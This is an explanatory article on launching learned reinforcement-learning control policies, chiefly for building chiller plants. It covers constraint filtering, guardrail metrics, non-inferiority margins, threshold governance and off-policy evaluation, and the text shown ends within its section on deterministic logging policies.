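# Launching learned control policies: stop conditions, rollback, staged rollout and exposure in online tests

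## What a learned control policy is and what a launch has to decide

A learned control policy is a rule, trained from data, that maps what a system such as a cooling plant, a taxi fleet or a car senses to the next action on that system. Engineers often train such a policy by reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which software adjusts its choices to increase a numerical reward over time. Launching the policy means letting it control real equipment that another controller was running. Whoever launches it has to decide whether it may take control, over how many machines or people, under which conditions, and what will make it hand control back.

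### A cooling plant as the model case

Many large buildings use a chiller plant, which makes cold water and pumps it to the rooms that need cooling. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, ran a learned policy on two such plants, one on a university campus and one in a complex of shops, flats and a clinic. The project was a collaboration between DeepMind, Google and Trane, which provides building management systems. This section takes all its basic terms from the project's set-up.

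Every five minutes, sensors record temperatures, water flow and which pieces of equipment are running. The *state*, written *s<sub>t</sub>* for time *t*, is a list of these measurements as numbers. Luo and colleagues kept 50 of the available measurements. The policy, written π, turns each state into an *action*, *a<sub>t</sub>* = π(*s<sub>t</sub>*). The action has 12 parts, some switches and the rest setpoints. A setpoint is a target, such as chilled water at 6°C, that a simpler control loop inside the equipment tries to hold, so the policy never moves a valve itself.

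The *reward*, *r<sub>t</sub>*, scores each step. In this plant it is the energy used in those five minutes with a minus sign in front, so less energy means more reward. Training looks for the policy with the largest expected total:

max<sub>π</sub> E<sub>π</sub> [ Σ<sub>t</sub> γ<sup>t</sup> *r<sub>t</sub>* ]

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The small π under the E means that the average is taken over the states this policy leads to, which would be different under another policy.

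That sum does not include comfort. Switching the plant off would use the least energy, so the limits on temperature and flow have to be separate constraints on the actions and on the sensor readings that follow.

Before the experiment, each plant ran on hand-written rules that determined which chillers to start and which setpoints to give them. The *incumbent controller* is the system in charge before the learned policy, and the *fallback controller* is the trusted one that takes over when the learned policy stops. At both sites the old rules filled both roles, because the engineers had modified the building management system to switch safely between the rules' settings and the policy's. An operator might prefer a cruder fallback than the incumbent, such as a fixed set of cautious setpoints.

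A policy's *operating range* is the set of states in which it may act and the actions it may take there. It usually covers only some of the plant's possible states and actions. Luo and colleagues did not let the policy control the order in which the chillers start and stop, because that order could change only every few weeks, while the other actions worked on a scale of minutes or hours. They also blocked some actions in some weather, because the plant has a separate mode for days cold enough to cool the water without running the compressors.

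### An invented operator with 40 buildings

A hypothetical operator cools 40 buildings, each with one plant of this kind. Each plant needs a decision every five minutes, which comes to 288 a day per building and 11,520 a day across the fleet. The water leaving each plant must not be warmer than 9°C.

The incumbent controller mostly keeps to that limit, but it has one serious temperature excursion per 100 site-days. A site-day is one building running for one day, and a serious excursion is a breach of the limit long enough to matter to the people or equipment inside. Across 40 buildings, that rate means one serious excursion every two and a half days, or about 146 a year. Requiring zero excursions to launch the learned policy would therefore hold it to a standard the incumbent has never met. In real plants, Luo and colleagues found that the hand-written rules also broke the stated constraints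 at times, in some cases because people had set those constraints too tight.

### How launching a policy differs from launching a software feature

A control policy affects its own future inputs, whereas a change to a web page's layout leaves the next visitor much as before. Suppose the policy in one of the 40 buildings saves energy at two in the afternoon by letting the water warm a little. At three it faces a warmer building and chillers with less spare capacity, a combination the incumbent may never have produced. Similarly, when a dispatch policy sends a car to a passenger, that car is missing from its old district ten minutes later. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, treats this effect of a policy on the states it meets as the mark of a field deployment. Old logs, and running the policy on live data without letting it act, are therefore only partial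 tests, because the states in the data are ones the incumbent caused.

Luo and colleagues ran into another weakness of the incumbent's logs. The hand-written rules gave the same answer whenever the conditions were the same, so many settings barely varied in the historical data. A model trained on those data often learned to ignore the actions and predict from the state alone. Its prediction error looked fine, but it was of little use for choosing between actions, which was its purpose.

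Another difference is that a learned policy may be retrained during the trial. The developers of the cooling policy retrained its prediction model every day on all the data collected so far, favouring data from the hours when the policy was in control because those hours covered more kinds of action. A three-month trial with daily retraining tests about ninety versions of the controller. Approval of the first version does not obviously extend to the last, so the operator has to choose between freezing the policy for the trial and approving the retraining procedure as well.

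Daily retraining can help. Facebook used Horizon, a platform for training and serving such policies, to retrain a policy daily that decides which notifications to send. According to Rawat, the policy at first performed about as well as the old system, then did better as its own data replaced the old logs. Energy savings at one of the two cooling sites also grew over time, but Luo and colleagues could not separate the effect of more data from the effects of software fixes and cooler autumn weather.

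It can also lock in a mistake. A policy that wrongly rates an action as bad will stop taking it, so it gets no new data to correct the rating. Recommendation systems have a similar, well-documented problem, in which a learner tends to keep recommending whatever earlier systems showed most. Rawat describes how YouTube's engineers had to reweight their logs to correct for this. In the live system, the correction nearly tripled the nominations of videos from outside the historically top ranks.

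An average gain can hide a loss in one city. DiDi, a ride-hailing company, compared a learned dispatcher with its existing one in five cities for two weeks, alternating the two every three hours. Driver income was 1.342% higher with the learned dispatcher on average, weighted by the number of calls, but the table that Rawat reproduces shows a fall of 0.739% in one city. That city supplied about 4% of the calls, so its loss barely changed the average. The table has no margins of error for individual cities and the fall may be noise, but a company that looked only at the average would have had no reason to check.

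Rare events are even harder to see in an average. In the invented fleet, 100 site-days contain 28,800 decisions. Suppose a serious excursion lasts an hour, or 12 decisions, and the water runs 3°C warmer than usual. A learned policy that doubled the rate from one excursion per 100 site-days to two would raise the average water temperature by 36/28,800, or 0.00125°C, which is too little for any thermometer in the plant to register. Over the same period, the policy might also cut the energy bill by 10%, and that saving would be visible every day.

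### From offline tests to wider control

A learned control policy is usually tested offline on logged data, then in simulation. Next it runs in *shadow mode*, in which it receives live data and software logs its choices while another controller acts. The policy then gets limited live control, and later wider control. *Launch gates* are decision points between these stages, where the operator requires specified evidence before the policy moves to the next stage.

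Few projects go through every step. Luo and colleagues had no simulator accurate enough to use, so they went from historical data to the live plant, checking the model's predictions in between. A simulator can also mislead. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) compares a learned controller with a rule-based one on an industrial energy system. Over 90 simulated days, the learned controller was cheaper, at 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour against 8.8, and kept the supply temperature slightly closer to its target. Over three days on the real system, it was more expensive, at 8.6 cents against 8.3, and its temperature deviation was 3.5 degrees, compared with 1.1 for the rule-based controller. Three days is a very short trial, and the cost difference could easily reverse. The temperature result is harder to dismiss, because the learned controller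 had done better on that measure in simulation.

A launch can limit live control in two ways, and launch plans go wrong when they confuse them. It can limit the number of units the policy controls, such as buildings, cities or users, or it can limit the operating range within each unit. Horizon limited the units by giving a new policy a fraction of the production traffic. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of plant control systems, mainly limited the operating range at a Saudi gas plant and expanded it in stages. It introduced its learned controllers in three phases, section by section, until they ran the core process of the unit that strips acid gases from the raw gas (Yokogawa, 2025).

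For the invented operator, the two dimensions carry different risks. With the full operating range in one building, the policy makes 288 decisions a day, any of which may take the plant somewhere new, and on the worst day one building loses its cooling. In forty buildings, in mild weather, and allowed to shift the setpoint by only half a degree, the policy makes 11,520 decisions a day, each of which can do little on its own. But every building runs the same software, so a misread sensor format or a bad retraining run affects all of them in the same five minutes. If the operator widens both dimensions in one step and excursions then rise, it cannot tell whether the policy handles the new states badly or the new buildings are harder to cool.

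### Where learned control runs today

Rawat finds that field applications of reinforcement learning are rare outside games, robotics and language model training, and that adequately documented ones are even rarer. The best public evidence comes from companies describing their own systems.

Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia is a clear case of direct control in heavy industry. Several reinforcement-learning agents run the acid gas removal there without an operator approving each move. Yokogawa reported that the plant used 10% to 15% less steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the acid gases) and about 5% less electricity, though a detailed evaluation was still under way. The company has since moved towards selling such control as an ordinary product. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announces a version of its main plant control system with AI functions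 as standard and support for "AI control", on sale from 19 November 2026. It is unclear how many plants will turn on AI control.

Other operators have not handed over control. Evonik, a German chemical company, has AI-based process models in live use at Marl and Antwerp, but its published method has operators review the recommendations before adjusting anything. Automatic transfer to the control system is still in development, according to Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations*. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) describes an experimental policy that holds the plasma in a fusion device at the right height. In simulations on four reconstructed versions of the plant, it recovered from an initial offset within about 10 to 19 milliseconds, too fast for a human to approve its actions. The paper also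 reports that the policy took over this control on the device itself.

Commerce has the largest deployments by number of decisions. DiDi's published results date from 2022, when the learned part of its system already set values for a dispatcher that matched drivers and passengers every two seconds. Alibaba's policy for reordering stock is more recent. As of October 2025, it covered every product on the company's Tmall platform, more than 100,000 items in about 20 main warehouses, and was retrained roughly every six weeks. Rawat calls it the clearest public case of a learned policy running an entire replenishment operation, but adds that the account comes from a preprint that omits confidential details and that nobody has independently audited.

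Waymo carries passengers in cars without a human driver, and since late 2025 it has done so on freeways as well. These cars need a built-in fallback controller, whereas Tesla's supervised driving system relies on the person behind the wheel as the fallback.

It is unclear whether Google's data-centre cooling system, famous as a success of reinforcement learning, actually used it. Rawat does not count the system as confirmed reinforcement learning unless a public primary source shows that it is more than predictive control, in which a model forecasts the results of possible actions and the controller picks the best. Yet Luo and colleagues, many of them at Google or DeepMind, wrote that their core algorithm was similar to the one cooling Google's data centres, and Rawat accepts their building trials as reinforcement learning. The disagreement is partly about a label. If a model trained on data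 selects the setpoints, the system is a learned control policy under either name, and its operator faces the same decisions about when to trust it. The descriptions of Google's system in this dispute go back to 2018, however, and do not establish what runs in its data centres in 2026.

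## Writing down the limits the policy must keep

An operator needs two kinds of limit on a learned policy. Action limits, such as "never set a chiller above 11°C", restrict what the policy does, and software can enforce them exactly by checking each action before sending it. Observation limits, such as "the water leaving the plant stays at or below 9°C", restrict later sensor readings. Software cannot enforce these exactly because the readings also depend on the weather, the people in the building and the condition of the equipment, so the controller has to predict the readings and choose its actions accordingly.

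### The objective with its limits

Luo and colleagues added both kinds of limit to the reward objective of their cooling policy, which they called BCOOLER:

max<sub>π</sub> E<sub>π</sub> [ Σ<sub>t</sub> γ<sup>t</sup> *r<sub>t</sub>* ]

subject to *x* ≤ *a<sub>t</sub>* ≤ *y* at every step *t*,

and *c<sub>s</sub>*(*s<sub>t</sub>*, …, *s<sub>T<sub>c</sub></sub>*) ≤ *u*

The aim is still to maximise the expected total reward, but every action must lie between its lowest and highest permitted values, *x* and *y*, and a chosen summary of the coming sensor readings, *c<sub>s</sub>*, must not exceed the limit *u*. The summary is usually the highest value that one sensor will reach before the time *T<sub>c</sub>*.

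Many developers instead subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the plant breaks a limit. This discourages breaches, but the policy will still break a limit if the energy saving outweighs the penalty. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review, points out that penalties cannot guarantee that any single decision stays within the limits. One remedy it lists is to replace each forbidden action the policy outputs with the nearest permitted one. There is some evidence that such corrections help. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a cooling policy that first imitated an existing controller and then had its actions corrected by software broke temperature limits far less often than one trained with penalties.

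The textbook formulation, a constrained Markov decision process, limits an average. It requires *J<sub>C<sub>i</sub></sub>*(π) ≤ κ<sub>*i*</sub>, where *J<sub>C<sub>i</sub></sub>*(π) is the expected total of some cost, such as time spent too hot, and κ<sub>*i*</sub> is the permitted total. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) warns that this guarantees safety only statistically. A plant that stays cool for 99 days and overheats for an hour on the hundredth satisfies an average limit of one hour per 100 days, even if that hour is dangerous.

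Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get penalty values from the people who ran the buildings. They also knew they could not guarantee future readings, so they settled for a design that keeps observations within their limits as long as its predictions are correct.

### How BCOOLER filtered its actions

BCOOLER had to respect 59 limits on actions and 24 on observations. The action limits included ranges for each setpoint and pump. Some observation limits were complicated. For example, one temperature had to stay below a bound calculated from six other values, some measured live and others chosen by the facility manager. Managers could easily judge whether a situation was acceptable, but nobody had ever asked them to list every unacceptable situation in advance.

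Every five minutes, the software generated up to 100,000 candidate actions that satisfied all the action limits. An ensemble of ten neural networks then predicted the energy use and the 24 limited readings over the next 15 minutes for each candidate. The networks had the same structure but started from different random weights, so they tended to disagree about actions with little data behind them. A candidate survived only if, for every observation limit,

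μ + ασ ≤ *u*

where μ is the average of the ten predictions, σ is their standard deviation (a measure of how far they disagree) and α sets how cautious the filter is. Luo and colleagues used α = 1. From the survivors, the software usually picked the action with the best energy score, which also counted disagreement against it. About 5% of the time it tried a promising but less certain action, again only from the survivors.

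The invented operator's limit is 9°C. For one candidate action, the networks predict 8.6°C on average with a standard deviation of 0.3. With α = 1, these add up to 8.9°C, so the filter keeps the action. For another action, the average is also 8.6°C but the standard deviation is 0.5, which gives 9.1°C, so the filter drops it. With α = 2, it would drop both. A larger α makes breaches less likely, but it also leaves fewer actions to choose from, and sometimes none.

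Setting α = 1 is not very cautious. If the true reading followed a bell curve with the predicted mean and spread, an action that barely passed the filter would break the limit about one time in six. The real risk could be higher, because σ measures only how much the networks' predictions differ. Ten networks trained on the same faulty sensor data can make similar predictions that are all wrong. Luo and colleagues therefore tested separately whether the model responded sensibly to changes in the actions.

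The filter also covered only the next 15 minutes. A chiller was not supposed to switch on and off more than once every two hours, so one could be turned off only if the others could handle the load for the next two hours. Hand-written rules, rather than the networks, determined when to turn a chiller off. The building management system also ran its own safety checks and could change an action before passing it on.

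During the trials, BCOOLER stayed within the observation limits most of the time, about as often as the incumbent. The trials were too short to test each safeguard separately, so it is unknown how much the filter contributed. Rawat does not count the two trials as a broad and lasting rollout. Newer systems have reportedly saved more. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites savings of 14% to 21% from a learned policy in a working data centre, though it still lists safety during exploration among the method's difficulties.

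### Limits that conflicted or were too tight

At some steps in the trials, BCOOLER produced no action because every candidate action broke at least one limit. Control then went back to the hand-written rules. The engineers traced these failures to contradictory limits, which they fixed with Trane.

Such contradictions are easy to write. Suppose one manager at the invented operator asks for chilled water no warmer than 7°C on humid days, to keep the air dry. Another asks for water no colder than 7.5°C when few people are in, to protect a lightly loaded chiller. Each request is sensible, but no setpoint meets both on a humid Sunday when the building is nearly empty. The old control code may have resolved this conflict for years by applying whichever rule came last.

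Limits that were too tight were harder to spot, because the policy kept running. Luo and colleagues found them by comparing BCOOLER's decisions with the incumbent's. Several times the incumbent had taken an action that BCOOLER would also have chosen if its limits had allowed it. A limit that applies to only one controller also makes it unfair to compare their energy use. The team worked with Trane to relax these limits.

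An operator can catch many problems with the proposed limits before launch by checking them against the incumbent policy's logs. If the incumbent broke a limit on 200 days last year and nobody complained, either the limit is wrong or nobody was watching that sensor, and someone who knows the plant has to decide which.

### From a list of hazards to guardrail metrics

The filter checks one action at a time. To decide whether to give the policy wider control, the operator also has to evaluate weeks of operation. This requires *guardrail metrics*, measures that must not get worse by more than a stated margin, however much other measures improve. The operator can start by asking the people who run the buildings what could go wrong. Each hazard then needs something to count, a threshold, a length of time, a margin and one named person responsible for it.

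For the invented operator, part of the list might look like this. The last two numbers in each row are events per 100 site-days.

| Hazard | Event to count | Owner | Incumbent's rate | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms or equipment overheat | Supply water above 9°C for 30 minutes | Operations manager | 1 | 0.5 |
| Damp air causes mould | Indoor humidity above 65% for two hours | Tenant services manager | 4 | 1 |
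| Chillers wear out early | More than six chiller starts in a day | Maintenance manager | 3 | 1 |
| No spare cooling if a chiller fails | All chillers above 95% load for an hour | Chief engineer | 2 | 1 |

Each limit includes a length of time so that a brief spike when a chiller starts doesn't count as much as an afternoon without cooling. It also names an owner to settle disputes, such as whether an excursion during a power cut counts.

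An operator cannot set a margin for a hazard that has never happened, because there is no observed rate to base it on. If water has never frozen inside one of the operator's chillers, it almost certainly won't freeze during a trial of a few months, whichever controller is better. The operator has to guard against freezing with a fixed lower bound on the setpoint and the equipment's own cut-out switch.

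Published studies of building control state their limits in different ways. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* cites one controller that changed comfort by less than 0.5°C, another that kept rooms within 1.2°C of their setpoints, and a third that kept the predicted share of dissatisfied occupants below 10%. Because these figures measure different things, they don't show which building was the most comfortable.

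Software companies have used guardrail metrics for years. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify decides whether to release a change. In its example, the success metric is minutes of music played, and minutes of podcasts played is a guardrail, in case listeners switch from podcasts to music. Spotify also checks every metric for signs of harm and checks that the test is sound, for example that the two groups are the expected sizes. According to Spotify's *What is a Guardrail Metric?*, 58 teams ran 520 experiments on the mobile home screen in 2025, with required guardrails attached to the screen so that no team could skip them by accident. An operator of 40 buildings could likewise attach its list of guardrails to the buildings, so that each new version of the policy is tested against the same ones.

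### Non-inferiority margins

A *non-inferiority margin* is the largest worsening that a test allows. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the choice of the non-inferiority margin* (2005) acknowledged that the name is a little misleading. A non-inferiority trial shows that a new drug is not worse than the old one by more than a small amount fixed beforehand, not that it is as good.

For a harm such as overheating, let δ be the learned policy's rate minus the incumbent's, and let Δ be the margin. The test assumes that δ ≥ Δ, meaning that the policy is unacceptably worse, unless the data show otherwise. The operator calculates a 95% confidence interval for δ, a range of differences that fit the data reasonably well, and the policy passes if the whole interval is below Δ. A policy that is worse by Δ or more has at most about a 2.5% chance of passing.

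Many tests instead assume no difference and approve the change unless the data show harm. Schultzberg, in *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics*, prefers to require evidence that any harm is within the margin. He lets teams new to testing begin by checking only for evidence of harm, since this is simpler and better than having no guardrail. That seems reasonable for a music app, but it is a poor way to judge rare physical harm, because a small test will hardly ever find any.

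Suppose the operator runs the learned policy in ten buildings for ten days, or 100 site-days. At the incumbent's rate, the operator would expect one serious excursion. A standard one-sided test for a higher rate would be significant at the 5% level only with four or more. If the policy doubled the incumbent's rate, the test would still show "no significant difference" about 86% of the time. Even seeing no serious excursions would prove little, since a policy with twice the incumbent's rate would have none in 100 site-days about one time in seven.

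American road engineers made this mistake in the 1970s, when many states began to let drivers turn right on red. Statistics Done Wrong's *Statistical power and underpowered statistics* recounts how a consultant in Virginia compared twenty intersections before and after the change. Crashes rose from 308 to 337, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the consultant concluded that the change had not affected safety. If the counts varied only by chance, they were consistent with anything from a 6% fall to a 28% rise. The new rule would have failed a test with a 10% margin, or the consultant would at least have needed more data. Later, larger studies found clear increases in collisions and pedestrian accidents, in some cases of up to 100%.

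*Suffering from a Non-inferiority Complex?* (2019), from the online clothing retailer Stitch Fix, says that choosing the margin takes judgement as well as statistics. For overheating, the operator picked 0.5 serious excursions per 100 site-days, which across 40 buildings would be 73 more a year on top of the present 146. The operations manager may well find that shocking, and it is better to have the argument before the trial. A much smaller margin, such as 0.1, would be less than the uncertainty in the incumbent's own rate. With 146 excursions in a year, chance alone makes that rate uncertain by about 0.17 either way.

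A small margin also needs a long trial. If the learned policy is exactly as good as the incumbent, each controller needs roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × 2λ / Δ<sup>2</sup>

site-days for the policy to have an 80% chance of passing. The 1.96 comes from the 95% interval, the 0.84 from the 80% chance, and λ is the incumbent's rate of 0.01 per site-day. With a margin of 0.5 per 100 site-days, or Δ = 0.005, that is about 6,300 site-days for each controller, which is ten months with 20 buildings on each. Doubling the margin would cut the trial to eleven weeks, and halving it would stretch it to almost three and a half years. All of these figures assume that excursions happen independently. A heatwave that hits many buildings at once would make the trial longer still.

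Using several guardrails makes the test longer. Schultzberg and colleagues show that if a change must pass every guardrail, no single test needs a stricter significance level, since an unacceptable change still has to pass the test for the guardrail it violates. But a harmless change can fail any one of them by chance. If it has an 80% chance of passing each of four independent guardrails, it will pass all four only 41% of the time. The operator can raise that to at least 80% by planning each test for a 95% chance of passing, which takes about two-thirds more data.

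### From the manager's sentence to a testable rule

The operations manager's original request was, "The water mustn't get too warm, and certainly not more often than now." Turning this request into a rule means settling several things she had no reason to mention.

A written temperature limit needs to specify which sensor it applies to. In one of Luo and colleagues' plants, a sensor inside a chiller read 2°F (about 1.1°C) higher than the one in the common supply pipe, although both measured nearly the same water. The operator names the sensor in the common supply pipe and checks its calibration before the trial. The operator also checks units, because Luo and colleagues found sensors that used different units from the limits.

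The limit needs both a temperature and a duration. The manager says that time above 9°C starts to matter after half an hour, which is six readings in a row at one reading every five minutes. The rule also has to say when an excursion ends, or water hovering around 9°C could count as five excursions in an afternoon. The operator requires an hour at or below 9°C before a new excursion can begin.

"Than now" is also vague, because last year's rate may not apply to a hotter summer. The operator therefore compares the two controllers over the same weeks, much as Luo and colleagues did by alternating controllers daily. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) warns that a margin in a drug trial may no longer be appropriate if the older treatment performs differently from what the planners assumed. Similarly, if the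 operator chose a margin assuming that the incumbent had one serious excursion per 100 site-days, but it had four during the trial, the operator would have to find out why before relying on that margin.

The finished rule reads:

> A serious excursion is six consecutive five-minute readings above 9.0°C on the common supply sensor. It ends after twelve consecutive readings at or below 9.0°C. The learned policy passes if the 95% confidence interval for the difference in serious-excursion rates (learned minus incumbent, over the same weeks) lies entirely below 0.5 per 100 site-days.

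The operator also needs a rule for bad data. According to the draft guideline, a carelessly run trial makes two treatments look more alike than they are, so a non-inferiority test is easier to pass. A sensor stuck at 7°C, for example, would show no excursions under either controller. The operator therefore excludes any building-day with a frozen or missing supply reading, whichever controller was running, and reports how many days it excluded for each. If the learned policy has many more excluded days than the incumbent, someone should check whether the policy was causing the gaps.

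Because the comparison takes ten months, it cannot be a condition for the first week of live control. The early stages have to rely on close monitoring and a quick way to return to the incumbent. The confidence interval in the rule also assumes a single analysis at the end. An operator who wants to check the results every week and act on them needs a sequential test, which accounts for repeated analyses.

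### Fixing thresholds before the results, and changing them afterwards

Spotify's experiment-planning software prompts teams for the margin when they create an experiment (Spotify, 2020). People who have already seen the results can usually find a threshold that the policy passes, often without meaning to cheat. Suppose that after three months the learned policy has had more serious excursions than the incumbent, and an engineer notices that most lasted 30 to 40 minutes. He proposes counting only those longer than 45 minutes. He may be right that shorter ones do no harm, but he proposed the change because the policy was failing, and the 2.5% error rate no longer holds for a threshold chosen that way.

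Some limits will turn out to be wrong. Luo and colleagues had good reason to relax theirs, since some were impossible to satisfy and others forbade what the incumbent controller did routinely. But their paper describes the changes only in general terms, so readers cannot tell how many of the 83 limits changed, or whether any changed after the energy results started coming in.

The invented operator keeps a dated log of changes to a guardrail's wording. Each entry gives the old and new wording, the reason, the evidence, who asked for the change and who approved it. The guardrail's owner approves changes, and should not be someone whose bonus depends on the energy savings. The operator then scores all earlier data for both controllers under both wordings and publishes the results side by side.

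In the sixth week, a technician finds that the supply sensor in building 17 reads 0.6°C too high. The operator corrects both controllers' readings since the last calibration and leaves the 9°C limit unchanged. To justify his 45-minute proposal, the engineer has to show that shorter excursions are harmless, using room temperatures or equipment records gathered separately from the trial. If the manager agrees, the new threshold applies to a fresh comparison, and the old result stays in the log as a failure.

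The baseline needs the same protection after a learned policy passes. If that policy has a true overheating rate of 1.4 per 100 site-days and becomes the new baseline, its successor could pass the same test at 1.8. After a few rounds, the buildings would overheat twice as often as they did under the hand-written rules, although every version had passed. The operator can prevent this by comparing every later version with the original rules, and by keeping a few buildings on those rules to measure their rate in current weather.

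## Testing the policy before it controls anything

The ten-month comparison with the incumbent can start only once the learned policy is running real plants. Before then, the operator can test the policy on the incumbent's logs, on live sensor readings that it receives without acting on them, and perhaps in a simulator. These tests cost little and can't overheat a building's occupants, but none of them shows how a real building responds to the policy over a whole day.

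### Estimating a policy's value from old logs

Off-policy evaluation uses data from one policy to estimate how well another would do. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a natural gate before deployment. A narrow confidence interval above the current policy's value suggests the new policy is safe to launch, while a wide one means the data cannot support a confident claim.

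The basic method is importance sampling, which gives more weight to logged stretches of operation that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. It needs an incumbent that chooses partly at random. Let π<sub>b</sub>(*a*|*s*) be the probability that the incumbent takes action *a* in state *s*, and π(*a*|*s*) the same probability for the new policy. A trajectory τ is a run of *H* consecutive states, actions and rewards, with total reward *R*(τ). Each logged trajectory gives one estimate,

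ρ̂(τ) = *R*(τ) × ∏<sub>t=1…H</sub> π(*a<sub>t</sub>*|*s<sub>t</sub>*) / π<sub>b</sub>(*a<sub>t</sub>*|*s<sub>t</sub>*)

and the operator averages these over all the logged trajectories. The average is correct in expectation if the incumbent sometimes takes every action that the new policy might take.

Suppose the incumbent sets the water to 6°C or 7°C with equal probability, and the new policy chooses 7°C with probability 0.6. Each logged decision at 7°C multiplies the weight by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each one at 6°C multiplies it by 0.8. This works well for a single decision, but a run of 50 decisions at 7°C, a little over four hours, gets a weight of 1.2<sup>50</sup>, or about 9,100. Over a full day of 288 decisions, the typical weight is about 0.003, although the average over all possible days is still 1. Nearly every logged day therefore contributes almost nothing to the estimate, which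 is determined by a few rare days with very large weights.

Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give the general result, which researchers call the curse of horizon. If the ratio of probabilities is never above *C*, the error of the estimate is at most on the order of

*V*<sub>max</sub> √( *C<sup>H</sup>* log(1/δ) / *n* )

where *V*<sub>max</sub> is the largest possible total reward, *n* is the number of trajectories and δ is the permitted chance that the bound fails. With *C* = 1.2 and 50 steps, guaranteeing a given accuracy takes thousands of times as many trajectories as it does for one step. Only policies very close to the incumbent escape, with *C* around 1 + 1/*H*. For a day in one of the 40 buildings, no action could then be more than about a third of a percent likelier than under the incumbent, and hardly anyone would bother to launch such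 a policy.

The method may fail without any sign of it in the data. Rawat reports a variance estimate from 100,000 simulated episodes that was lower at 64 steps than at 32, which is impossible for the true variance. The trajectories that make the true variance large were too rare to appear in the sample. An operator who checks the spread of the weights may therefore be reassured by a small spread even when the estimate is worthless.

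### A lower bound as a pass mark

Before a launch, the operator mainly needs to know how bad the policy could plausibly be. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, calculated a lower confidence bound for this purpose. They first cut every weighted return above a threshold *c* down to *c*. This can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the clipped average is also valid for the original one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's true value is at least

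*Ȳ* − 7*c* ln(2/δ) / (3(*n* − 1)) − √( 2*V* ln(2/δ) / *n* )

where *Ȳ* and *V* are the mean and variance of the clipped returns. A large *c* inflates the second term and a small one lowers the mean, so the method uses a twentieth of the data to choose *c* and the rest to calculate the bound.

A test of the new bound used a simulated car that must rock back and forth to climb a hill, with 100,000 trajectories of up to 20 steps and returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weighted returns averaged 0.191. The largest in the data was about 316, and the largest possible was about 2.5 billion. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that depends on the largest possible value, gave a lower bound of −5,831,000 on the policy's value, which is true but useless because the value cannot be negative. The new method gave a lower bound of 0.154.

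Thomas and colleagues also tested an advertising policy in a simulator trained on data from a large company's website. The existing policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per 20-step trajectory and the new one about 0.086. They needed two million trajectories to show with 95% confidence that the new policy was better. The website had several hundred thousand visitors a day, so it could collect that many in about a week. The invented operator's 40 buildings produce only 576 trajectories of 20 decisions a day, so collecting two million would take nine and a half years. Each trajectory would also cover only 100 minutes, which is too short to include an afternoon's build-up of heat.

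The same three researchers then used the bound to decide whether to accept a new policy. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), the user chooses a minimum performance and an error rate, and the software returns a new policy only if its lower bound reaches that minimum. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". The software uses a fifth of the data to pick one candidate and the rest to test it once. If engineers instead tested two candidates on the same data at a 5% error rate and accepted whichever passed, they could accept a bad policy up to 10% of the time.

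The risk of passing a bad policy also grows with repeated releases. "High Confidence Policy Improvement" originally put the chance of passing at least one bad policy over *k* rounds at no more than 2δ, where δ is the error rate allowed in each test, but its errata (Thomas, 2017) corrected this limit to *k*δ. With daily retraining for three months and a 5% error rate per test, *k*δ is 4.5, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. Keeping the overall risk to 5% would mean testing each of the 90 versions at an error rate of about 0.06%, which takes even more data.

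Methods with looser guarantees need less data. In the 2015 experiments, a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, could certify improvements with as few as 50 trajectories. It and the other methods passed bad policies less than 0.6% of the time, below the permitted 5%. But the bootstrap's error rate is only approximate, and all of these methods assume that the system stays the same. A chiller plant changes as dirt builds up on the heat exchangers and sensors drift. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes high-confidence evaluation as relatively underdeveloped, and importance-sampling bounds as often too conservative.

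### When the incumbent always made the same choice

The hand-written rules at Luo and colleagues' sites had no randomness. Suppose such rules always set 6°C on mild mornings and the new policy always sets 7°C. Every logged mild morning then gets a weight of zero, and so would every mild morning in ten more years of logs.

*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) shows that for single decisions, the error in the estimate equals the expected reward from the actions the incumbent never takes. If rewards cannot be negative, the estimate is too low, and Thomas and colleagues prove that their lower bound stays valid. When an operator is estimating a harm, however, an estimate that is too low makes the policy look safer than it is. If the new policy overheats buildings only at settings the incumbent never used, the estimate includes none of that overheating, and the policy appears perfectly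 safe.

Several methods try to evaluate a new policy using logs from one that always takes the same action under the same conditions. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) uses cases near the boundary between two actions. If the rules start a second chiller at a load of 600 tons, hours at 595 and 605 tons are nearly alike except for that chiller, so comparing them shows its effect near 600 tons, but little about its effect at 300. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) uses the randomness in users' clicks, which has no equivalent in a chiller plant.

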